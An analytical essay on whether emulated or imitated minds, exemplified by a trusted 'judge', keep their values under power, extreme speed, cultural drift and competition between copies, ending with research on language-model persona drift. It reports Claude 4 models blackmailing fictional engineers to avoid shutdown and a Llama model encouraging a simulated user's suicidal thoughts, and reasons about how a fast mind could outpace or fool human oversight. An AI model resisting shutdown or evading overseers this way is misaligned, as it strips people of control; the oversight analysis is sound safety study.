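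The evolutionary argument is hard to test. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly egalitarian, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, so few of our ancestors could have held the kind of power it describes. Ordinary learning could produce the same result, since people who always get their way may come to expect it. Revolutions may also favour ruthless people, so some leaders who seem to have been corrupted by power may have been ruthless from the start.

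If power reveals character, a kind judge is a good choice for operators, but her record in court, where she is constrained, is weak evidence of how she would behave without constraints. If Yudkowsky is right, even her sincerity is little evidence of how she would use power, because people who later abuse power are also sincere beforehand.

### Games with real money

In many experiments on power, volunteers remember a time when they had power or play the boss for a few minutes. Sturm and Antonakis have criticised these methods because volunteers can guess how the researchers expect them to behave. Bendahan and colleagues instead gave Swiss business students control over other people's money.

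In the first experiment, 162 leaders each made one anonymous decision about how much they and their followers, who were in the same room, would earn. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. A leader could instead give up 10 points to raise each follower's pay by 20, or take 50 extra points and reduce the followers' combined pay by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and reduced their followers' combined pay by 180. Both selfish options lowered the group's total earnings.

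In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later ran the same game with 149 leaders at another European university. The table shows the share of leaders who chose a selfish option.

| Followers | Options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

Adding the greediest option made selfish choices more common in both experiments, but adding followers did so only in the first. Neither change tests power alone. The extra option tripled the most a leader could gain, so it increased temptation as well as discretion. And when a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost only 20, which may have felt less harmful than taking 60 from one person.

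Giurge and colleagues also tested the leaders' moral reasoning after telling them their role but before they made their choice. The test measured how much weight people gave to principles such as justice in dilemmas unrelated to the game. Leaders with three followers scored almost half a standard deviation lower than leaders with one. The evidence that this change in reasoning led to selfish choices was weak.

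In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, 168 leaders each made 15 decisions over three stages. Beforehand, only 3 per cent of the students taking part said that a responsible leader should choose the selfish option. All the leaders began with one follower. The researchers then picked some at random to receive two more followers in the second stage and access to the greediest option in the third. Among leaders who had said that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly, 47 per cent of those whose power stayed low kept to that standard throughout the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power.

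Students who had scored higher on an honesty questionnaire weeks earlier made fewer selfish choices at the start. But the researchers found no sign that honesty weakened the effect of gaining power, though a study this size could have missed a modest difference. An honest judge might therefore behave better at first without being any more resistant to corruption.

Leaders whose power stayed the same behaved much as they had at the start, and selfishness rose most clearly when the greediest option became available. This suggests that people respond quickly to the power they currently have, though the game was too short to rule out slower changes.

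Power affected leaders with high testosterone more than twice as strongly as those with low testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) found that gaining power increased feelings of entitlement among people whose testosterone was already high. Both studies measured people's natural levels, so another trait that accompanies high testosterone could be responsible. If the hormone itself is the cause, operators might be able to lower the risk by adjusting an emulation's simulated testosterone, though this would also change her in other ways.

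### Findings that did not hold up

Some famous results on power have failed to replicate, including one by Galinsky and colleagues (2006). They asked volunteers to recall having power over someone or being in someone else's power, and then to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Of those who recalled having power, 33 per cent drew the E so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to others, compared with 12 per cent of the other group. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing things from another's point of view.

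FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one failed attempt to replicate this work. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried again in person and online. Their overall odds ratio was .85, where 1 would mean no effect, with a margin of error from .55 to 1.33. Recalling power for a few minutes probably has little effect on people's ability to take another's perspective. These experiments did not test the effect of holding power for decades, as with a judge who has not needed to consider anyone else's view for eighty years.

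Research on social class has a similar history. Piff and colleagues reported seven studies in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (2012). In two of them, drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians. *Social status and unethical behavior* (2023) describes larger repeats of both driving studies, and neither found this pattern. FORRT counts two failed replications of the original paper and one with mixed results.

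*Social class and prosociality* (2025) combined 471 studies to test whether poorer people help more because they depend on each other, or richer people help more because they can afford to. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), whose researchers led the project, people of higher class were slightly more helpful and generous. Class is only a rough stand-in for power, but these results give little reason to think that wealth alone would corrupt the judge.

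### Power, respect and being watched

Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior*, pooled 132 samples and found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with higher status, meaning more respect from others, behaved more ethically. On this evidence, a judge whom people feared but no longer admired would be the most likely to behave unethically. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that gaining power makes people more helpful than gaining status does, at least for kinds of help that don't improve the helper's standing.

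Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, analysed experiments with 14,871 people and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on helping and generosity. The effect seemed to depend heavily on whether others could see what people did. Power increased helpful behaviour by 0.75 standard deviations in public and reduced it by 0.37 in private, although the margin of error for the reduction just included zero.

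The figure for visible behaviour is less reliable than it looks, because it rests on only ten results. Two come from a thesis and two from a published article with exactly the same sample sizes and proportions of women as the thesis, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted the same volunteers twice. Those four results are also among the largest. Still, if power makes people generous mainly when others are watching, overseers should worry about a fast mind, because humans would see very little of what it did.

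### Promotions and lottery wins

Surveys that follow people into management show modest changes in personality. In *Longitudinal bidirectional associations between personality and becoming a leader*, Asselmann, Holst and Specht (2023) compared 2,683 Germans who became leaders with more than 33,000 who did not. The future leaders were already more extraverted, emotionally stable and willing to take risks years before their promotion. After being promoted, they became less extraverted, less willing to take risks and less conscientious, and their self-esteem rose. By contrast, in *Can becoming a leader change your personality?*, Li and colleagues (2021) found that people became more conscientious after becoming leaders.

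The two studies disagree about conscientiousness, one of the traits people would most want in a trusted emulation. Neither found anything like a general collapse of character, but most of these leaders were ordinary managers with bosses of their own. Leaders already differed from other people before they were promoted, so it would be misleading to compare the two groups and blame power for the gap. People who enjoy dominating others tend to seek authority and often get it.

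Lotteries largely remove this problem, because chance decides which ticket-holders become rich. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade afterwards, while their happiness and mental health changed less. Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) surveyed 342 American winners and found that those with bigger prizes were more opposed to inheritance taxes but hardly differed from other winners in their broader political views.

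These results suggest that sudden wealth shifts people's opinions on matters that affect their own money but leaves most of their other opinions unchanged. However, the studies did not measure honesty or kindness. Lottery winners also gain no authority over anyone, while the judge would have authority and speed as well as wealth.

### Long-serving executives, mayors and dictators

Chief executives often get worse at their jobs if they stay long enough, but how long that takes depends on the industry. *How Quickly Do CEOs Become Obsolete?* (Henderson, Miller and Hambrick, 2006) followed 98 chief executives of food companies and 228 of computer companies. In the stable food industry, performance improved with tenure and fell only among the few who served more than 10 to 15 years. In the fast-changing computer industry, it declined from the start. This decline looks more like the rigidity that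 Hanson predicts for old emulations than like moral corruption.

Evidence from Italian mayors comes closer to showing corruption. A 1993 reform limited mayors to two terms, but those already in office could serve one more term than newcomers. *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) uses this difference to separate the effect of long service from the qualities of people who win repeatedly. An extra term led to fewer bidders for public contracts, higher costs, and more contracts for local firms and for firms that had won before. The mayors need not have become worse people for this to happen, because contractors also had longer to learn how to please them.

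Papaioannou and van Zanden (2015) found that longer rule by dictators went with slower economic growth and worse institutions. It is hard to tell how much of this the dictators' characters explain, because weak institutions make a dictator harder to remove, and a ruler who has made many enemies may cling to office for his own safety.

### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in *Hubris syndrome: An acquired personality disorder?* (2009) that high office can cause a personality disorder. They listed 14 symptoms, including contempt for advice, recklessness, a belief that one answers only to God or history, and treating the nation's interests as identical to one's own. A diagnosis requires at least three symptoms, including one of the five that are specific to the syndrome. The symptoms should appear only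 after someone has held power for some time, and they usually fade once that person loses it.

Owen and Davidson examined a century of American presidents and British prime ministers. They diagnosed the syndrome in one president, George W. Bush, and four prime ministers: David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair.

The two men worked informally from biographies and public records, and they knew whose behaviour they were judging. Owen had also led a party that opposed Thatcher. Selection is another problem, since Thatcher and Blair were the longest-serving prime ministers in the study, and nobody lasts that long without winning several elections. A leader who has won three may have good reason to trust her own judgment, and the public may see more of her confidence as her position becomes safer.

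Garrard and colleagues (2014) looked for more objective signs in the speech of Thatcher and Blair, and in that of John Major, whom Owen and Davidson had not diagnosed. Blair used the words "I", "me" and "sure" more often over his time in office. Three politicians are too few to show that power caused such changes, and the topics a leader discusses also change over ten years.

If the syndrome is real, its tendency to fade after people leave office is mildly encouraging, because it would mean that their old character survives and that removing power can bring it back. But these politicians held the highest office for three to eleven years, and they went home to families and friends who had known them before. A judge who stepped down after two centuries might have no earlier way of life to return to.

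### What keeps powerful people in check

Some of the best evidence is for the effect of accountability on how people use power. Ferraz and Finan (2011) studied government audits of Brazilian towns and found that mayors who could run for re-election misused 27 per cent less money than mayors in their final term. The gap remained after adjusting for political experience. The mayors who could run again misused less because they had more to lose, not because they had become better people.

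Accountability does not always make people more careful. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that it encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to an audience that

- has views they don't know
- wants accuracy
- cares about how they reach a decision rather than which decision they reach
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate right to ask.

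A fast mind could undermine the first and fourth conditions just by having so much time. If the judge had years to study her overseer between meetings, she would learn what he thought and how to satisfy him, while he would know less and less about her work.

The volume of work makes this worse. Suppose she writes one ruling per subjective day and her overseer can read 40 a week. At a speed-up of 5 she writes 35 a week, and he can read them all. At 1,000 she writes 7,000, and he can read about 0.6 per cent. Random sampling would still give him a good chance of seeing some evidence of habitual corruption. If she took bribes in 500 cases, the chance that he would read at least one of those rulings is

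1 − (1 − 40/7,000)⁵⁰⁰ = .94

or about 94 per cent. But he would have to recognise the bribe when he saw it, and she could have spent months on the justification. If she took a single enormous bribe, he would almost certainly never read that ruling. AI systems that run at her speed could read everything, though people would then have to trust those systems as well.

Elections and reappointments would also become weaker checks on power. At a speed-up of 1,000, a judge who must seek reappointment every calendar year would face a hearing once every thousand subjective years. At a speed-up of 5, she would face one every five subjective years, about an ordinary term of office.

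The risk of losing power can keep people honest, but it can also make them behave worse. In five experiments, Maner and Mead (2010) gave volunteers authority over a group. Those who craved dominance sometimes withheld useful information or excluded talented members when they might lose their position, but not when it was secure. An emulation whose operator might switch her off at any moment would have about as insecure a position as anyone could. The threat might do little harm if she didn't crave dominance, but operators would have to be sure of that before relying on it.

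Moral identity is the only safeguard that would be part of her own mind. DeCelles and colleagues' result suggests that it helps, but Bendahan and colleagues did not find that honesty protected people in the same way, and both studies were short. Her idea of what a moral person does could also drift, until she sincerely believed she had a duty to overrule slower people.

Having companions who speak honestly may be the easiest safeguard to neglect. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) found that chief executives who received more flattery and agreement rated their own judgment more highly and were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly. The judge's human critics would be too slow to argue with her as equals. Companions running at her speed could, but only if she did not control who they were or how long they ran. Copies of herself would keep up but would share her blind spots.

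### From decades in office to centuries

Louis XIV reigned for 72 years, starting when he was four. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a reign of that length in 26 days. Very few people have held supreme power for even half as long, and they differ in so many other ways that nobody can reliably estimate from their lives how character changes with time in power. Most of the experiments on power lasted no more than an hour or two, which the same mind would experience in a few seconds.

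If people mainly respond to the power they have at the moment, as the money games suggest, the judge's conduct should change soon after she gains power and then hold fairly steady, even over centuries. Operators could see much of the damage early, and might reverse it by taking the power away. But if each year of deference makes the next abuse feel more natural, good conduct in her first decade would be weak evidence of how she will behave later. The Italian mayors got worse results after one extra term, but we can't tell from this whether the mayors changed or the people around them did.

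Human rulers also grow old. Courtiers plan for the succession, rivals wait, and the ruler may worry about how people will remember him. An emulation does not die of old age, so the people she governed could not simply outlast her.

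## How would a society of emulated minds change its members' values?

Good company would probably keep an emulated judge sane, but it could also change her values, because people learn what is normal from those around them. If everyone in her town slowly came to tolerate small favours from litigants, she might too. A society of copies could also change even if every judge in it kept her values for life, because judges with different values might do the work more cheaply and take over the courts.

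### Small closed communities

In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied Bennington College, a small women's college in rural Vermont. Most students came from well-off conservative families, and most of their teachers were liberal. Before the 1936 presidential election, 62 per cent of first-year students supported the Republican candidate, compared with 15 per cent of third- and fourth-year students. Newcomb also followed individual students and saw the same shift. About 25 years later most of the women he traced were still fairly liberal, especially those whose husbands and friends agreed with them. Emulated minds running 1,000 times faster than humans would live through three years at such a college in about 26 hours.

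The judge would be much older than these students and probably harder to sway. But adults in closed communities also change their norms. For some eighty years, members of Israel's kibbutzim shared their income equally, whatever job they did. Many communities gave this up when it became expensive after a debt crisis in the 1980s, and by about 2010 roughly three-quarters of them paid people according to their work. In *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), the economist Ran Abramitzky found that richer kibbutzim were more likely to keep equal sharing and that the most skilled members were the most likely to leave.

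A few determined people can change a convention. Centola and colleagues (2018) had groups of 20 to 30 people agree on a name for a face in a photograph, then planted members who insisted on a different name. The new name usually took over when the planted members made up about a quarter of the group, and failed when they were fewer. In a town of thirty emulations, a quarter is about eight people. But nobody in the experiment cared much about the name, and people presumably defend their idea of justice harder.

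Newcomers can erode a norm as well as absorb it. Jacobs and Campbell (1961) asked small groups in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The light was still, but people left to themselves typically saw it move about four inches. Planted members said about fifteen, and the others went along. The researchers then replaced one person at a time until none of the original members remained. The exaggerated estimates persisted for four or five rounds of replacement after the last planted member left, then faded towards what people see unprompted. A town whose residents never die or leave would have no replacements to erode its norms in this way.

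These results apply less well to imitations. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models discussing values in groups drifted little, but often had not held their assigned values to begin with.

### Norms over generations

Societies can reverse a moral judgment within one lifetime. In Gallup's polls, 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent did in 2021. A society of emulated minds running 1,000 times faster could change as much in 23 days.

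Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, says a major reason values change is that one generation dies and the next disagrees with it, and expects minds that don't age to avoid this. But people also change their minds during their lives. American support for same-sex marriage rose from just over a tenth in 1988 to almost half in 2010, and Baunach (2012) attributed most of the rise to people revising their views. This seems unusual, since Kiley and Vaisey (2020) found that on most questions, American adults who change their answers tend to drift back. A society of ageless emulations might therefore change more slowly per subjective year than ours does, though not on every issue.

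Other norms barely change for centuries. Voigtländer and Voth (2012) compared German towns that had massacred their Jewish residents during the Black Death with towns that had not. Almost six hundred years later, in the 1920s, attacks on Jews were about six times as likely in the first group. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, so isolation may have helped preserve the hatred.

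Norms in human communities therefore change at no single speed and in no reliable direction. Bennington's students adopted the views of the people they admired, the kibbutzim responded to financial conditions, and some German towns kept a prejudice for twenty generations. To predict the judge's values, an operator would need to know not only that she lives in a closed community, but also whom she admires there, what the community loses by keeping its norms, and how often outsiders arrive.

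### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson uses "cultural drift" to mean the movement of a culture's norms away from those that help it survive and grow. His main example is the fall in birth rates. A judge can try a new filing system by herself, and her colleagues will copy it if it works, but she can't do the same with a new rule on what counts as a bribe, because such a rule works only if everyone follows it. Good norms of this kind therefore spread mostly when the communities that have them outgrow or outlast the others. Hanson thinks this process has weakened, because modern cultures change faster, seldom die out and increasingly resemble one another.

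In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he asks whether emulations and other digital minds would do better:

- Change of every kind would be much faster, with an economy that might double every few months.
- Selection would be stronger. At subsistence wages, a community with costly norms could fail as easily as a poor village did several centuries ago.
- Variety could go either way. Cheap communication pushes towards one world culture, but different groups might handle the transition to digital life differently.
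- Norms would wander within each culture about as much as ours do, because emulations would inherit our mixture of reluctance to change and admiration for people who campaign for it.

The faster change would seem slow to emulations running at high speed. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson supposes that the economy doubles every month. At 1,000 times human speed, each doubling takes about a subjective century, compared with roughly 15 years for people today. The judge would find her world unusually stable, while her human overseer would see a century of its history pass every five weeks.

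Hanson also predicts that emulations on subsistence wages would return to the values of farmers. In his view, farming forced people to accept hierarchy, hard work and strict religion, and wealth has since let them drift back towards the looser values of hunter-gatherers. A 2016 Econlib critique of his book objects that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated. This weakens the theory but does not refute it, because differences between rich and poor people within one country may not show what happens when a whole society becomes poor. The lottery winners described earlier hardly changed their general political views, but they had become richer, not poorer, and still lived among the same people.

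In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* Hanson hopes that market competition among AIs would be strong enough to end cultural drift. Competition would stop norms from wandering at random by pushing them towards whatever grows fastest, so it would not protect the judge's values and could take norms even further from them. A reader replied that the obvious adaptation for an AI culture would be to cut humans out altogether.

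### Should people accept the change?

Hanson concludes that we should accept changes in digital minds' values if they are similar in style and degree to those humans would have gone through anyway, even though digital minds would go through them sooner. He also warns that strict control over digital minds could amount to slavery. It would stop them from forming their own cultures, and they might treat humans badly if they later broke free. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he compares people who reject such a future to parents who disown a child, and urges them to study the child's life closely first.

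His standard is somewhat persuasive, because it is hard to condemn an emulated society for changing as much in 300 years as ours has. But as *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* points out, earlier humans don't endorse the drift of later humans' values either. If emulations came to approve of something terrible, it would not be reassuring that our descendants would eventually have approved of it anyway. We also can't check whether the standard has been met, since nobody will see how history would have gone without digital minds.

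The parental comparison also fits the judge badly, because the operators chose her for her values and parents don't choose a child that way. Her speed does matter to the people who appear in her court. She would live through three subjective centuries in less than four months, so she would apply the morals of a distant age to people who had hardly changed.

### Competition between copies

The stronger selection Hanson describes could act on individual minds as well as on cultures. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, also assumes subsistence wages. When wages barely cover hardware rent, a slightly more productive lineage (all the copies descended from one scan) can outbid the others, and the others can no longer afford to run.

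Owners of emulations would be under pressure to experiment. An owner could try a thousand changes to an emulation's training or software, delete the failures and copy the best result. Shulman warns that if a change raised output but risked insanity or altered values, competition could force everyone to adopt it. Suppose a change makes copies 3 per cent more productive but drives 2 per cent of them mad in each generation, and the owner can replace those at little cost. The lineage still grows by a factor of 1.03 × .98 = 1.009 relative to its rivals, so the change spreads.

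Small advantages are enough if they last. Suppose one lineage of judges occupies 0.1 per cent of the available hardware and grows 1 per cent more than the others in every generation. Its share after n generations is

.001 × 1.01ⁿ ÷ (.001 × 1.01ⁿ + .999)

If a generation is one subjective month and the judges run at 1,000 times human speed, the takeover goes like this:

| Generations | Share of hardware | Calendar time |
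|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 300 | 1.9% | 9 days |
| 500 | 13% | 15 days |
| 694 | 50% | 21 days |
| 1,000 | 95% | 30 days |
| 1,156 | 99% | 35 days |

For the first week or so an overseer would see almost no change. The extra 1 per cent could come from something as minor as rechecking the evidence less often, or from skipping the precautions against drift. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, notes that minds which care less about value drift use fewer resources to prevent it. If the original judges used 1 per cent of their hardware to check themselves and the newcomers didn't check themselves at all, the original judges would disappear.

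The example assumes that the advantage stays constant and that no new variants appear for almost a century of subjective time, and neither is likely. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users who copied the AI assistants of more successful users when their own results were poor. Because selection was moderate and new variants kept appearing, the population stayed near one region of strategies and no single type took over. But a takeover could be more abrupt than the table suggests. If the faster lineage bids rents up by 1 per cent, a judge who was just breaking even would fall short by 1 per cent of her income each subjective year. Savings worth one year's income would run out after a subjective century, or 37 days of calendar time.

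Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, takes the same logic much further. Emulations might outsource parts of their thinking to specialised modules until no human-like mind was left, or they might give up humour, friendship and play for non-stop work. He argues only that these outcomes cannot be ruled out. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson makes a firmer prediction that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply value having more descendants.

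### Does competition also preserve values?

Beren Millidge argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) that human values such as kindness, loyalty and anger at cheats evolved through competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Competition also doesn't always make everyone alike, because when one type becomes common, others gain by exploiting its weaknesses. If every court used copies of the same judge, lawyers would soon learn which arguments fooled her, and a court with a different judge would have an advantage.

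Millidge expects cooperative values to develop only where agents have roughly equal power, deal with each other repeatedly, remember who cheated and can't calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them. Emulations would meet some of these conditions better than AI systems designed from scratch, since their minds start out human. Differences in speed would undermine the equality of power, because a judge running at 1,000 times human speed has little need of a reputation among people running at normal speed. Competition might also favour values that are recognisably human but differ from the judge's own, such as loyalty to copies of oneself, which is undesirable in a judge.

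Shulman thinks competition would reward this loyalty. He expects groups of copies whose members would accept deletion for the group's sake to do best, partly because they could keep restarting from a saved state before their values diverged. Selection would then favour minds that hardly drift, though it need not favour the ones people trusted. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that such groups would grow very large, because copies that adapt to different jobs may also come to differ in values, and detecting and removing those differences could take substantial resources. He observes that nations share values much less closely than organisms and small teams do.

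### Change within a mind and replacement by another

The rise of farming shows how a way of life can spread without persuading anyone. According to Assadi, early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. The resulting change in humanity's average values does not show how many people changed their own.

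An operator needs to know whether the judges are changing their minds or being replaced by faster judges, because the remedies differ. If they are changing their minds, he can bring in outsiders, start fresh copies who will find the local customs odd, or compare each judge with her earlier self. None of this helps if they are being replaced. On the day the last careful judge in the example ran out of money, every judge could still pass a test of her own stability.

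Bostrom sees only two ways to stop replacement. Society can prevent the unwanted kinds of mind from arising, or it can change which kinds have the advantage. He considers prevention hopeless as a complete solution, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and because ordinary learning can produce new variants even when copying is perfect. Society could change the advantage by taxing some kinds of mind and subsidising others. In the example, a tax that cancelled the faster lineage's extra 1 per cent of growth would keep the lineages' shares constant. A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18* proposed treating all the copies of one person as a single citizen with one vote and one basic income, so that nobody would gain political power by copying themselves.

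Such rules work only where no rival can ignore them. Shulman notes that if economies double within weeks, a country that permits the more productive minds could soon overpower one that bans them. Carlsmith adds that an agreement can end a race that all the competitors dislike, but can't satisfy a mind that wants growth for its own sake. Stopping such a mind requires control from above, which could itself become tyrannical. Bostrom thinks only a single worldwide authority could stop it, while Assadi thinks close cooperation between states, or weapons that strongly favour defenders, might also be enough.

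An operator who runs one town of trusted emulations decides who gets hardware, so he doesn't face this problem within the town. But he can create selection by accident. Suppose he makes 100 copies of the judge, lets them work for a subjective decade, and then replaces them all with copies of whoever cleared the most cases. The top performer out of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If speed and patience correlate at −0.2 among the copies, the new judges will on average be 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations less patient than the group he started with. This is half the ordinary spread among copies of one woman, so the change would be small at first, but it could grow if he repeated the process every decade.

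## Do language models that imitate people keep a stable character over long runs?

Language models can maintain an assigned character or goal for hours, but their behaviour can also change quickly when their input text changes. Starting a new session usually undoes the change, and humans have no equivalent reset. No experiment has run long enough for us to infer much about stability over centuries. Many imitations also resemble their human sources only loosely to begin with.

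### No records of a 300-year-old

If a faithful emulation of the judge runs for three centuries, her brain's rules of learning determine what she becomes. A language model that imitates her has only records to learn from. It can predict a sixty-year-old judge because many judges of that age have left writings, but there are none from anyone aged 300. If an operator tells the model that the judge has sat for 250 years, the model has to extrapolate, and nobody can correct it because nobody knows the right answer.

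*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) hints at what the model would fall back on. The researchers investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They think the models' safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models reverted to what they had learned from the text in their initial training. On this account, a model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in science fiction often do.

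In the text that language models are trained on, people who live for centuries appear almost only in fiction and myth. Jonathan Swift's Struldbruggs, the immortals in *Gulliver's Travels*, become peevish, vain and incapable of friendship, while other authors' immortals are wise. A model imitating a judge who has lived for centuries could make her callous or wise because novelists have imagined immortals that way. It could also ignore the passage of time and keep portraying her as she was at sixty, which would make her seem perfectly stable. We could not learn from any of these outcomes how the real judge would have changed.

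### How close the likeness is at the start

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people to build an imitation of each one, then gave the imitations a standard social survey. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives their relative accuracy as 85 per cent. Relative accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, since people don't always give the same answers when they take a survey twice.

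*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a later dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions on subjects from personality to prices. Models matched about 72 per cent of the answers, or 88 per cent after the same adjustment. This implies that people repeated about 82 per cent of their own answers (0.72 ÷ 0.88).

These figures may overstate the likeness, because a model can score well just by predicting what most people would say. Suppose 90 out of 100 judges would refuse a certain gift. A model that predicts refusal for all of them is right 90 per cent of the time but identifies none of the ten who would accept. The correlation between people's answers and their imitations' answers shows whether a model can tell people apart. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, a large study, found that this correlation was only .20 on average, and that the imitations were only modestly more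 accurate than a generic model.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same weakness with personality questionnaires. Even when the average error was low, many models' answers stayed close to what people in general would say. GPT-4, a 2023 model, captured individuals best, but still with limited success. Newer models might do better.

This weakness is especially serious for the judge, because operators would choose her for being unusual. At a correlation of .20, the imitation of someone two standard deviations above average in honesty would on average be only 0.4 standard deviations above. An emulation whose resemblance to its source fell by 1 per cent a year would take about 160 years to become that different from its source. The comparison makes imitations look somewhat worse than it should, because noise in people's answers lowers the correlation and a judge leaves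 far more writing than a survey volunteer does.

Training on more human data also helps, at least for predicting how groups answer. *Synthetic Personalities* cites models trained on 2.9 million answers from 210 social-science experiments. They predicted the spread of answers in new studies 12 to 13 per cent better than OpenAI's GPT-4o.

All these tests compare an imitation with a person at roughly one point in the person's life. Researchers could also build imitations from the first wave of a survey such as MIDUS and check whether they predict the same people's answers twenty years later. Even if every prediction were correct, the test would cover only twenty of the judge's three hundred years.

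### Weights and context

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The context is the text the model works from, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any notes. Events during a conversation affect the model only through the context, so starting a new session restores the original behaviour but also erases everything the imitation has learned since it started.

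A model's context can hold only a small part of a human life. If the judge thought at 150 words a minute for sixteen hours a day, she would get through 144,000 words, or about 190,000 tokens, daily. A context of a million tokens would hold about five days of this, while a century would take seven billion. An imitation that ran for a century would have to rely on summaries and notes, or its operators would have to train it on its own experience.

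Such training changes the weights, and starting a new session doesn't undo that. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output, rare patterns are lost first. A model imitating a person chosen for rare qualities might therefore lose those qualities first. Most of the experiments on drift don't change the weights, so they test only changes that a new session can reverse.

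### Persona drift

A persona is the character a model presents, such as a helpful assistant or a particular judge. Persona drift occurs when the model departs from that character during a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2024) had the model LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself and found significant drift within eight rounds.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) discusses likely causes of drift. Instructions at the start of a conversation seem to lose influence as more text follows them. Training also rewards models for answers that people like, so they tend to go along with whoever they are talking to. People like to please each other too, but the judge's character doesn't depend on written instructions. Models also drift in a direction that people don't, because they tend to revert to their default manner when their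 instructions lose influence. An imitation of the judge could therefore become more like a generic assistant.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift inside three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, had each model play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and recorded its internal activity as it answered 240 questions in each role. They subtracted the average activity across these roles from the activity when the model answered as itself. The difference gives a direction inside the model, and the further the model's activity lies along it, the more the model behaves like its usual helpful assistant.

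The researchers then ran conversations of up to 15 turns on four subjects, with other AI models playing the user. The three models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's thoughts of suicide.

This drift was more like a judge being stern in court and gentle at home than a lasting change in a person's character, because it didn't accumulate. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell along the direction, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. The model's position seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on where it was before, although the earlier conversation also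 influences what the user says.

Lu and colleagues could also hold a model in place by applying this rule at several of its layers:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the assistant direction, with a length of 1, and τ is the floor, the lowest reading allowed. If the reading h·v is 3 and the floor is 5, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds two units of v to bring the reading up to 5. If the reading is 7, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, the rule cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that assigned harmful characters, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

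The rule holds a model to its assistant persona, so operators who wanted to preserve the judge would need a direction specific to her. That direction would at least stay valid as long as the model's weights didn't change, whereas in an emulated brain the neurons that indicate honesty could keep changing. Having a model play a character also carries a risk. The further its first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often it complied with a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations of .39 to .52. Models playing a demon also complied more often than models playing an angel, though the two characters are about equally far from the assistant.

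*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 long sessions of real work, mostly programming, instead of staged conversations. At various points, the researchers copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

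Twenty-three models received the contexts from one session, which ran to 9,643 steps. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like their answers were, 17 scored at least 0.30 lower after the real work than after the filler. A model that would normally say it had no preferences might choose Python. The shift often appeared by the first measurement and did not keep growing. Text from an unrelated session produced a similar shift, so the particular history hardly mattered. Replacing the early conversation with a summary didn't reliably remove the effect, but inserting one short exchange restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested.

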